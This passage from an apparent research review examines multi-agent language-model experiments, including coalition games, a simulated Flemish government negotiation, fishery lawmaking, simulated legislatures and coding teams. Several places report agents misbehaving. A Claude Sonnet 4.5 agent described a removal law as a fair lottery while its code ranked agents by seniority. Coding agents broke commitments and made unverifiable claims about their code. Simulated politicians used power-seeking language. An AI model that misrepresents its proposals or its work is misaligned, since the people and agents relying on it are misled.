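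When agents were simply asked which group they preferred, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable partition. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and the researchers' own protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, raised it to 73.2 per cent. Under this protocol, an agent lists the members' abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each group would perform, estimates the cost of coordination, and only then states a preference. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps lowered the rate by 7.8 percentage points, more than removing any other step. The protocol also raised the consistency of agents' answers to repeated questions from 64 to 86 per cent.

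Mixed groups were less stable than groups made up only of GPT-4 or Claude agents, but they answered more questions correctly, so choosing models for stability alone would reduce accuracy somewhat.

However, a partition can pass the paper's stability test without being stable. Because the paper's payoff formula favours working alone, the only truly stable partition is six groups of one. Random assignment would almost never produce it, yet 28.3 per cent of random partitions passed. They could pass because the test was based on whether agents said they wanted to move, not on a calculation of whether they would gain.

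The agents' reasoning could also be wrong. In an example from the paper, an agent values a two-member group at 0.42 and its own share at 0.14, when half of 0.42 is 0.21. The agents never exchanged messages or offers, so the experiment tested how they choose between groups, not how they might persuade others to join.

### A simulated Flemish government

Political parties form coalitions by negotiating a programme, and researchers can compare a simulation of the talks with the published agreement. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed the actual government.

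Ordinary models tend to be too neutral to play a party convincingly, so the researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party. They split each party's manifesto into passages and had a model turn every policy into a citizen's question with two answers, one giving the party's position in its own voice and the other opposing it or staying non-committal. They first trained the party's agent to imitate the first answer, so that it would write "we will" instead of "the party proposes". Imitation alone left the agent likely to become neutral again under pressure, so they then trained it to prefer the first answer to the second. During the talks, each agent could also look up passages in its manifesto.

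The talks covered 22 policy areas. A coordinating agent wrote a draft agreement after receiving the parties' positions and revised it over four rounds. This agent ran on the N-VA's model because, by Belgian custom, the largest party leads the talks. It was instructed to act as a neutral broker and was given figures for each party's voting power. In early tests, a coordinating agent without party training had favoured the moderate parties, even when it had the same figures.

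Van Mulders and colleagues ran the simulation three times, then used another model to trace each provision back through the parties' opening positions to their manifestos. About 44 per cent of provisions came intact from a manifesto, 14 per cent were weakened versions of manifesto proposals, and another 14 per cent combined proposals from different manifestos. A further 22 per cent, such as a target of spending 1.15 per cent of national income on education, first appeared during the talks with no source. The remaining 7 per cent came from opening positions that had no basis in a manifesto.

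The model then compared every provision with the real agreement. It found at least a partial match for 45.8 per cent of provisions, including a full match for 9.9 per cent. Tracing helped to identify the unreliable provisions. About 53 per cent of those that came unchanged from a manifesto had at least a partial match, compared with 25 per cent of those that had no traceable source. Education had the best results, while in finance and budgets only 1 per cent of provisions matched fully. No human expert checked a sample of the model's judgements.

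Negotiation may not explain the matches. The three manifestos belong to the parties that actually governed together, so many of their promises would match the real agreement even if the simulated talks added nothing. The paper doesn't compare the manifestos directly with the agreement, which would show how much the talks added. Gemma 3, which dates from 2025, may also have learned about the agreement from its training data.

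The N-VA also had the most influence in all three runs of the simulation, at about 40 per cent. This is plausible because the party held half of the coalition's seats, but the setup favoured that result because the N-VA's model wrote the drafts. More importantly, the researchers chose the three partners in advance, and no party could leave for a different coalition. The simulation therefore tests how agents write a joint programme but not how they choose coalition partners.

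### Does the talking change the outcome?

One way to test whether alliances are more than agreeable conversation is to stop a player from talking. O'Neill and colleagues did this in *Cooperate to Compete*, where one of the four players could neither start nor receive conversations. That player's win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent. This is the best evidence here that agents' deals affect more than the tone of their messages. But the other three players could still talk, so the silent player may have lost partly because they made deals against it. Silencing all four players would not resolve this, since one of them would still have to win. The researchers could instead count how often two players attack the same opponent with and without talks.

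The researchers also told an agent to choose one ally and keep returning to it. The agent kept 77 per cent of its promises, up from 71 per cent, but its win rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The fall could be due to chance. If it is real, loyalty to one ally reduced the agent's chance of winning, as one would expect in a game with a single winner.

In Diplomacy, talking may hold a strong player back. The model o3 was clearly ahead of Kimi K2 in games without messages, but the two scored about the same when messages were allowed. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, its alliances constrained its actions. However, the researchers did not test whether the gap between the two models really differed between the two versions of the game.

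Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. An agent can therefore send friendly messages and win without its conversation or its allies contributing much to the result.

None of these experiments includes the three-agent game in which any two agents can together take the whole prize. In that game, an agent that agrees to everything would accept both rivals' offers, although it could honour only one. Researchers could see which partner it chose, whether it used one rival's offer to get a better one from the other, and whether it kept its word if the excluded agent offered it more.

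## AI agents that write and vote on their own rules

In the alliance games, researchers decided which deals were possible and how many votes a deal needed. In a simulated governance body, agents make some of those decisions themselves by voting on rules, as they did on a small scale with CoopEval's contracts.

Many of these bodies manage a common-pool resource, a shared stock that its users can exhaust, such as a fishery or a computing budget. An influential early example is GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents running the same model shared a resource and had to keep it from running out. They could talk to each other but could not make binding rules. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and communication was key to the successes. One possible reason for the failures is that agents didn't foresee the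 effects of their own harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to help by telling each agent how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. An agent that follows this prompt still can't stop the others from taking more.

### A fishery with enforceable laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added lawmaking to GovSim's fishery and called the result GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining fish double in number, up to the most that the lake can hold:

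S(t+1) = min[C(t+1), 2 × (S(t) − total catch)]

Here S(t) is the stock at the start of round t, and C(t+1) is the lake's capacity in the next round. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

The lake starts full, with 100 units, in all three versions of the game. In the abundant version, its capacity stays at 100. Five agents need 35 units per round. If they catch exactly that, the remaining 65 would double to 130, but the lake holds only 100, so the next round starts with a full lake. The agents could even catch 50 and the lake would still refill, because the other 50 would double to 100.

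In the fatal version, capacity falls to 56. If five agents catch 35 units from a full lake, 21 remain and double to 42. Another catch of 35 leaves 7, which double to 14, enough for only two agents. Four agents could keep fishing indefinitely, since they would catch 28 and leave 28 to double back to 56. A group of five therefore has to find food outside the lake, remove a member or let somebody starve. In the middle version, capacity falls to 65 and the lake yields 32.5 units per round, slightly less than the 35 that five agents need, but they can all survive if they save enough of the early surplus.

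In each round, the agents choose their catches, discuss the situation and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, penalise overfishing, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. Software first tests each proposal on a copy of the current game. If the law breaks a basic rule, for example by creating resources from nothing, its author gets up to two chances to fix it. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and a majority can enact it. Unlike a promise in Diplomacy, an enacted law doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, because it runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

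The sandbox tests a law only against current conditions. An agent running Mistral Small 4 wrote a law to top up poor agents' accounts but left out the step that takes the money from the treasury. The law passed the test because no agent was poor at the time. Whenever an agent later became poor, the software cancelled the payment.

### More survival, but only when fish are plentiful

The table shows how often a group reached round 12 without anyone starving. Each figure comes from 40 runs, five for each of the eight models Rehm tested. Agents could still talk in the runs without laws.

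| Lake capacity | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant fishery, 30 runs succeeded with laws and 21 without. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons between groups with and without laws, which made it more likely that one would look impressive by luck. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21 per cent, so the benefit is plausible but not established. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

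A member removed by law does not count as having starved, so a run can succeed even if most of the group has gone. This happened in the only successful run with laws in the fatal fishery. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed cutting the group to the number the depleted lake could support. It described the law as a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The law removed four of the five agents, including its author, although a full lake could have fed four. Three of the four removed agents had voted for the law.

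### Why removal laws failed

Agents often drafted laws to remove members but rarely passed them. Of the 2,171 proposals that reached a vote across the three fisheries, 366 would have removed at least one agent immediately. Six of these (1.6 per cent) passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposals to limit catches.

Self-interest explains part of this. Nearly all the removal laws selected agents by a general rule, so an author might not know who would have to leave until the sandbox applied it. In the fatal fishery, authors voted for their own removal law 66 per cent of the time if it would remove only other agents, and 19 per cent if it would remove them too. (These figures exclude runs in which agents could reason at length.) But even agents that would have stayed voted for such laws only 18 per cent of the time.

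Rehm then tested whether the way a law appeared on the ballot affected the vote. He took a law from one game that removed any agent unable to feed itself once the stock fell below a threshold, and collected nearly 2,400 votes on several versions of it. In one version, the threshold was high enough for the law to remove an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. Agents voted for this version 8 per cent of the time. They voted 55 per cent of the time for a version with a threshold so low that the law had no immediate effect and the ballot listed none. These are percentages of individual votes, not of elections the law would win.

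Two-thirds of the voters who saw only a summary of the postponed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so voters had not simply overlooked it. Showing voters the law's full code instead of the summary lowered support for both versions, to 4 and 35 per cent, but did not close the gap.

These two versions differ both in when the removal happens and in whether the ballot names the victim. A follow-up experiment separated the two, with these shares of votes in favour:

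| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Postponing the removal affected support more than hiding the name did. The name mattered mainly when it was the voter's own. Naming the voter cut support for a postponed removal from 54 to 15 per cent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56 to 51 per cent.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice influences agents more than their ethical beliefs do. However, agents also had a sensible reason to prefer postponed removal, since it might never happen. In the games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 that named nobody. An agent might support a threat that discourages overfishing and still oppose removing a colleague today. A third of the ballots described an abundant lake, where removing anyone is pointless. But even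 when the ballot described fatal scarcity and removing somebody would have helped, support was much lower for immediate removal (18 per cent) than for postponed removal (55 per cent).

### What a reserve fund changed

In another set of runs in the fatal fishery, Rehm started the treasury with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. Five agents need 35 units per round and the lake yields 28, so the treasury could cover the 7-unit shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game.

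The success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, or 11 of 40 runs, and all five agents survived in ten of those 11. Removal laws fell from 23 to 6 per cent of proposals. Three models accounted for all 11 successes, and the other five failed every time, although the treasury held enough for everybody. With the reserve, the agents did not need to sacrifice anyone, but they still had to limit their fishing and write a payment law that worked.

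Letting agents reason at length before proposing and voting also raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, but every successful run involved removing members. Rehm's averages imply that about two agents were left in the runs that reached round 12, half as many as the lake could feed. The success rate alone does not show this difference between the two remedies.

Rehm also let one agent enact laws without a vote. Every removal law then took effect, but only 15 per cent of runs succeeded, not clearly better than with voting. The vote was therefore not the only obstacle. The single rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating power.

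### Rules from the agents or from a search

A developer could also write the rules in advance, or have a program search for good ones. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules found by such a search with rules that agents wrote themselves, across 180 runs. Groups of six agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, played in three environments. In the gridworld, two teams gathered materials for building projects. In the public goods game, agents chose how many tokens to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. In the trading game, agents swapped goods to meet private goals. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent with the lowest contribution, wealth or progress.

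Some groups had no rules. Others started with a blank constitution and could propose and vote on amendments every ten turns. These agents voted without debate, though the paper calls the process deliberation. The remaining groups had a fixed constitution produced by a search program, which had repeatedly prompted a model to revise candidate constitutions and tested the results in simulations.

The researchers scored each run as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm. Because the overseer always eliminated agents, the highest possible score was about 0.6. Each entry in the table is the average of ten runs.

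| Environment | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool × 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search produced the best rules for the gridworld and for the public goods game at its normal multiplier of 1.5. A second set of runs at that multiplier gave nearly the same scores. In trading, neither kind of rule made a clear difference. In the gridworld, the agents' own rules were not clearly better than having no rules.

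The comparison favoured the search because it judged its candidates by this score, while the agents didn't know the formula. Niranjani and colleagues also chose each winning constitution by its average over the same ten random seeds that they used for the comparison, so it might do somewhat worse on new seeds.

The ranking reversed when contributing to the shared pool lost agents tokens. With a multiplier of 0.75, six agents that each contribute 10 tokens turn a pool of 60 into 45 and get back 7.5 each, less than if they had all kept their tokens. The constitution from the search still required them to contribute everything, because the search had optimised it for a multiplier of 1.5. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier, and they scored highest. A developer could rerun the search for the new conditions, so this result is evidence against leaving rules fixed,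 not against using a search.

The search column understates the damage. The formula measures productivity against what full contribution would earn at the current multiplier, so a group that always contributes everything gets almost the same score each time, even though its members' earnings halved from 15 tokens per round to 7.5.

### Did punishment make the difference?

The three rules in the search's constitution for the public goods game required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to announce that they would do so, and to spend one token punishing an agent that had contributed less. Each token spent on punishment destroys three of the target's tokens. Niranjani and colleagues report that none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed this kind of punishment. They think this explains much of the difference in performance.

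Agents in 29 of the 30 groups did adopt some kind of administrative penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for anyone who contributed too little. But the simulation did not enforce these penalties, so they took effect only if agents chose to follow them. Only the ten groups in the public goods game had an action designed for punishing, and using it was risky because the overseer eliminated the poorest agent.

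The published scores also cast doubt on the importance of punishment. The paper's tables list harm, which in this game means tokens spent on punishment, as zero in every public goods run, but many of the scores are slightly lower than the formula gives with zero harm. At a multiplier of 1, the pool returns exactly what agents put in, so contributions cannot change a group's total wealth. Groups without rules still ended about 13 per cent poorer than groups with the search's rules, which leaves some wealth unaccounted for.

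Punishment would explain both discrepancies. The figures are consistent with about 58 punishment tokens per run in groups without rules, about 11 in groups that wrote their own, and almost none in groups with the constitution found by the search. If this is right, agents punished each other most when they had no rules, and gained little from it. The search's constitution may have worked mainly because it told agents exactly how much to contribute, and they complied. Rerunning the game without the punishment rule would show whether the threat of punishment also helped.

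### A proposal for agents with different owners

In both studies, the researchers controlled all the agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for agents that belong to different people and companies. The agents would write and vote on rules for dividing up work, software would carry out the rules, and people would settle disputes. The rules would be smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that run as written. Only people could change the system's constitution. Every agent would be traceable to an owner, who would put down a deposit and lose money if the agent misbehaved.

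AgentCity is still only a design. In their April 2026 paper, Ruan and Zhang present their claims as hypotheses and say that the experiments are in progress. Until then, they had run only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. In September, Rehm wrote that AgentCity still had no completed evaluation, and none seems to have appeared since. In the main planned experiment, 200 agents will work for 200 rounds under four levels of governance. Ruan and Zhang predict that groups will complete more than 80 per cent of their project milestones under the full system and less than 40 per cent without governance.

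Two problems are visible even without results. By the paper's estimate, the system would pay out about $98,700 a month at its default settings and take in only $51,000, so people would have to adjust the settings to keep it solvent. The system would also check for collusion by looking for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. This check assumes that honest agents rank proposals independently, but agents running the same model often make the same choice without any agreement, so it could flag honest agents as colluding.

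### Simulated legislatures

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a society over ten legislative sessions, with 17 AI agents playing roles that included ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. They gave the agents traumatic memories, hidden agendas and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters". The society then faced a 40 per cent budget shortfall and a severe water shortage.

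The researchers measured misconduct with software that scanned speeches, bills and media reports for power-seeking language, such as a call to bypass the legislature. The misconduct index averaged 1.85 with a minimal charter and free debate. It fell to 0.92 under a charter with instructions to put public welfare first and include minorities, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate. The agents enacted two policies in the first setup, six in the second and nine in the third.

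These results give no evidence about electoral rules, because all three set-ups with published results use first-past-the-post, although the simulation also offers proportional representation. The evidence about charters is also weaker than the index makes it look. The charter was text in the politicians' prompts, so it may have taught them to avoid the phrases the software counted without changing their aims. A better test would compare what the laws did, for example whether they restricted the opposition.

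*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated elections with real ones in seven countries. It also simulated committees, lobbying, budget talks and votes on 100 fictional bills. The study used four fairly small open models. The best at predicting elections, gpt-oss-20b, identified the party with the most seats in only two of the seven countries, even though the researchers had given the simulated voters the parties' previous vote shares. It was better at ranking the parties, and its ranking correlated at more than 0.6 with the real one in four countries.

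Results in the simulated parliaments depended heavily on the model. Committees rejected 28 per cent of bills with gpt-oss-20b and 2 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. Party discipline raised the share of bills that became law by 18 to 20 percentage points with two of the models, but lowered it by 3 to 12 points with the other two. Onami and colleagues found that removing party discipline reversed the outcome of 29 per cent of bills, more than removing any other feature. Some of those reversals could be random, and rerunning the simulation with nothing removed would show how many.

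With Qwen3-14B, about 90 per cent of legislators supported a bill after being lobbied only by groups that would gain from it, compared with about 30 per cent after being lobbied only by groups that would lose. Persuasion may explain only part of this gap, because the groups chose whom to contact and knew how the bill would affect each legislator's district. They may have mostly approached legislators who already agreed with them.

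### Why agents are poor substitutes for citizens

If one model's parliament passes more bills under party discipline and another's passes fewer, neither result reliably predicts what a human parliament would do. When a simulation does match real politics, the model may be reproducing patterns in its training data. Onami and colleagues found that richer simulated voters leaned conservative, as richer voters often do in real elections, but political scientists have written about that pattern for decades.

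Agents' votes can also depend on instructions more than would be normal in people. In another of Rehm's experiments, agents voted on a law that would remove them from a fishery with too little food for everyone. They accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 91 per cent after a note praising communal duty, and fell to 2.5 per cent after a note telling them to put their own survival first. The first note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so the 91 per cent figure overstates the effect of appealing to duty alone, but a researcher could still get nearly any result by changing the note.

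Direct comparisons with people are rare. Ruan and Zhang summarise the political economist Elinor Ostrom's experiments with shared resources, in which human groups achieved 37 per cent of the possible gains without communication and 97 to 100 per cent when they communicated repeatedly and chose their own penalties. They also cite Dante (2025), a replication with language models in which agents reached 100 per cent with agreements and penalties but failed when they could only talk.

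These simulations are better evidence about AI agents than about people, because AI agents are their actual subjects. If a company let its agents amend the rules for a shared computing budget, Rehm's results suggest two precautions. One is to test each proposed rule against several possible futures, including a shortage. That would have caught the payment law that failed as soon as somebody became poor. The other is to show voters what the rule would do in each future, and to whom, so that they don't approve a removal only because it hasn't happened yet.

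## Teams of agents working on one shared task

The agents in Rehm's fishery competed for food, so they had reasons to vote against each other. Agents that a company assigns to a single task serve the same principal and succeed or fail together. Such a team can still do worse than one agent working alone, because its members spend part of their effort explaining things to each other, and each has only part of the work in its context.

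### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents have no contact with each other. A final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a team lead divides up the task and checks what comes back. The other agents communicate only with the lead.
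- In a decentralised team, agents of equal standing debate for several rounds to reach agreement.
- A hybrid team has a lead, but its members can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The researchers tried these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

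Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. Kim and colleagues also report matching the tokens spent on reasoning, at about 4,800 per attempt. But the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens overall as single agents, perhaps because of their messages. They succeeded about as often (46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 for single agents) but had a third as many successes per thousand tokens.

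The researchers measured the overhead of teamwork by counting turns, each one round of reasoning and response. Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a centralised team 27.7, an overhead of 285 per cent. Overhead was 58 per cent for independent teams, 263 per cent for decentralised teams and 515 per cent for hybrid teams. When the total amount of reasoning is fixed, taking more turns leaves less reasoning for each.

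The paper measures error amplification in two ways, which give very different numbers. One divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents about 53 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. The other uses the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The 17.2 is easy to misread as meaning that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes.

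### Which tasks gained and which lost

The table shows average success rates, in per cent.

| Task set | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

Financial analysis gained the most because the work divides naturally into separate parts. One agent could follow regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the team lead then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources one after another and covered less.

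In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. A single agent made a stone wall in three short steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team created more work than it saved by assigning one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

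Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (35 per cent) and office tasks (66 per cent). The results for software and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This is plausible, since an agent that rarely fails leaves less room for improvement, but the rule has exceptions, such as command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the time and centralised teams still did worse. The researchers call the saturation effect at 45 per cent their most robust finding, but the term for it in their formula did not pass their strictest statistical check. The result that did pass was that success is higher on tasks where single agents do well.

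That formula predicts a combination's success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. In cross-validation, on data left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3 per cent of the variation in success. A simpler formula with only capability, tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 per cent, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was more useful for choosing between arrangements, picking the best of the five for 87 per cent of the left-out combinations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But those combinations came from the same six task sets as the data used for fitting, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a limited guide to success rates on unfamiliar kinds of task.

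### Two programmers changing the same code

Some work can't be divided as cleanly as financial research. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. For example, one might make images editable while the other added backups, and both would need to change the code that saves images. The two features were always compatible, but the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77 per cent of tasks, so the agents usually needed to coordinate their changes.

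The agents could exchange messages at any time, but each worked on its own copy of the program and saw only the description of its own feature. Software then merged their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

Pairs of agents succeeded about 30 per cent less often than a single agent, on average across five models. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the single agent's rate. The gap was smaller for two weaker models because they did badly even alone. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failures, since raising the limit of 100 actions per agent did not help.

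Khatua and colleagues identify three causes:

- Many messages were vague, late or inaccurate, and some direct questions got no answer.
- Agents did not keep their commitments. They ignored agreed points where their code was supposed to connect, and made claims about their code that the partner could not verify.
- Agents misjudged what their partner knew or planned. Some duplicated work despite warnings, or overwrote changes that they believed would merge cleanly.

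Messages reduced the number of clashes when the software merged the code, but did not raise the success rate. Two sets of changes can merge without a clash and still fail, for instance if one feature relies on a function that the other has altered. The separate copies probably made this worse, because an agent couldn't open its partner's files to check what had changed. In rare cases, pairs coordinated well by dividing up the roles or the code, or by negotiating a plan.

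Researchers had seen similar problems in earlier systems. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, which became a common reference. Kim and colleagues used its three categories: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. CooperBench's three causes are mostly forms of misalignment between agents.

### Building on progress that agents can check

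*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits from teamwork. All the agents in a team had the same goal and files, with no lead or assigned roles. They posted results and failures in a shared log, and scores on a shared board. Each agent started by claiming a different approach. Its instructions were to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of its own.

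One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with six to ten levels each and no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completes less than 1 per cent of the games when working alone. Teams of three completed 4.6 per cent. When three agents worked independently, at least one completed the game 1.4 per cent of the time. For groups of five, the figures were 8.0 and 2.2 per cent. It took 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five, or 4.3 and 6.6 times as many.

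The solve rates were low because this model could not complete most of the games under any arrangement. Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games, but the gains in those four were large. In one of them, single agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on ARC-AGI-3 without a team, so the experiment is useful as evidence about communication, not as a reason to use teams on these games today.

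The teams produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the extra tokens don't explain their advantage. The groups of 13 and 33 independent agents used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens, respectively, as the teams they matched. On two of the games where teams did well, the researchers gave one agent five times the usual number of moves, and it still did much worse than a team of five. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than the single agent.

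A second test shows how an idea can pass between agents. The agents had to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and a scoring service graded each version. In the best run by a team of three, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most neighbours, but its own program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message alone, made it faster and tried every rotation of each piece. A third agent then also counted contact with the sides of the rectangle. The final score was 0.945 out of 1, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single-agent runs. The comparison is fair on computing time because the 20 teams also contained 60 agents in total. However, it covers only the best run of each kind, so it doesn't show how well a typical team does.

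Park and colleagues use a simple model to explain why sharing helps. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs 1 hour for the first stage and 5 for the second, while another needs 4 hours and 2. Working separately, each takes 6 hours. If they share the first result as soon as either has it, they need 1 hour for the first stage and 2 for the second, or 3 in total. In general, if X(i, j) is the time agent i needs for stage j,

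T(independent) = the smallest, over all agents i, of the sum of X(i, j) over the stages

T(team) = the sum, over all stages j, of the smallest X(i, j) among the agents

In this model, the team is never slower, and its advantage grows with the number of stages. With one stage, the two times are equal. The model assumes that agents can recognise real progress, adopt it without extra time or effort, and then continue to search in different ways. If five agents all pursue the same idea after sharing it, the team searches no faster than one agent.

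Consistent with this, sharing did not beat independent work on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose official checker runs only when the agent has finished. Before then, agents have only partial tests. Single agents solved 52.5 per cent of the tasks and pairs solved 60.7 per cent. When two agents worked independently, at least one of them solved the task 62.4 per cent of the time. A user could match that last figure only with a reliable way to pick the right answer from the two, whereas the pair delivered a single answer. The researchers ran only two trials with pairs, so the small difference between 60.7 and 62.4 per cent may be due to chance.

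### Keeping a team from settling too early

An unfinished proof can't be scored, and agents that discuss one may converge on a wrong idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, studied this problem using concepts from research on human organisations, such as groupthink. They tested three arrangements of GPT-6.1 Sol agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35 per cent of the problems, a team of four solved 57 per cent, and what the researchers call a phased organisation solved 78 per cent.

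The phased organisation is meant to avoid "idea basins", in which a system gets stuck in one line of reasoning. It explores alternative ideas and has a team check each promising answer. An ordinary team can drop the alternatives as soon as one idea gains support. The tendency to follow a majority helped agents agree on a letter in De Marzo's experiment, but in mathematics it can end the search for a solution too soon.

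These percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 problems. The gain from an ordinary team to the phased organisation is therefore only about five problems, and it might be smaller in a larger test. Extra computing could also explain the gain, unless the three arrangements had similar budgets.

In another test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure improved results by up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. Management researchers call this contingency theory, the view that no structure is best for every kind of work.

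### Larger teams searching and building

Anthropic's search for software flaws suited a large team because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. A team of 45 agents searched 15 projects and found 266 flaws. The agents reviewed each other's finds, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. They made their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. The team had no clear cost advantage within the core code, so the experiment is better evidence that many agents can share a search without getting in each other's way than that communication makes the search cheaper.

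Building a program together is harder, because each part has to work with the others. In the fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours each and tracked their pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the decline was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The 80-agent teams running these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

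Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because they worked in separate files. Anthropic measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, and for the typical agent running these models it was almost none. Human programmers also divide up files to prevent conflicts, but this stops working when two features depend on the same code, as they often do in CooperBench. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with substantial sharing, and its teams still produced poor games.

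### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set the budget. Kim and colleagues fixed the total number of steps, so adding an agent left fewer steps for the others. Park and colleagues gave each team member the same budget as an agent working alone. This may be why centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Kim's command-line tasks, while Park's pairs did better than a single agent on a later version of the same benchmark. However, the studies also used different models and arrangements of agents.

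The token budgets differed even more. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, independent agents did better than teams until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. In Kim's study, a whole team averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Kim's teams may have run out of tokens long before sharing could help.

Teams can succeed at tasks whose steps must be done in order. The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game come in a fixed order, but each level takes a lot of searching, and whichever agent finds the solution can pass it on. A Minecraft recipe also has a fixed order, but it is easy to look up, so additional agents have nothing useful to search for.

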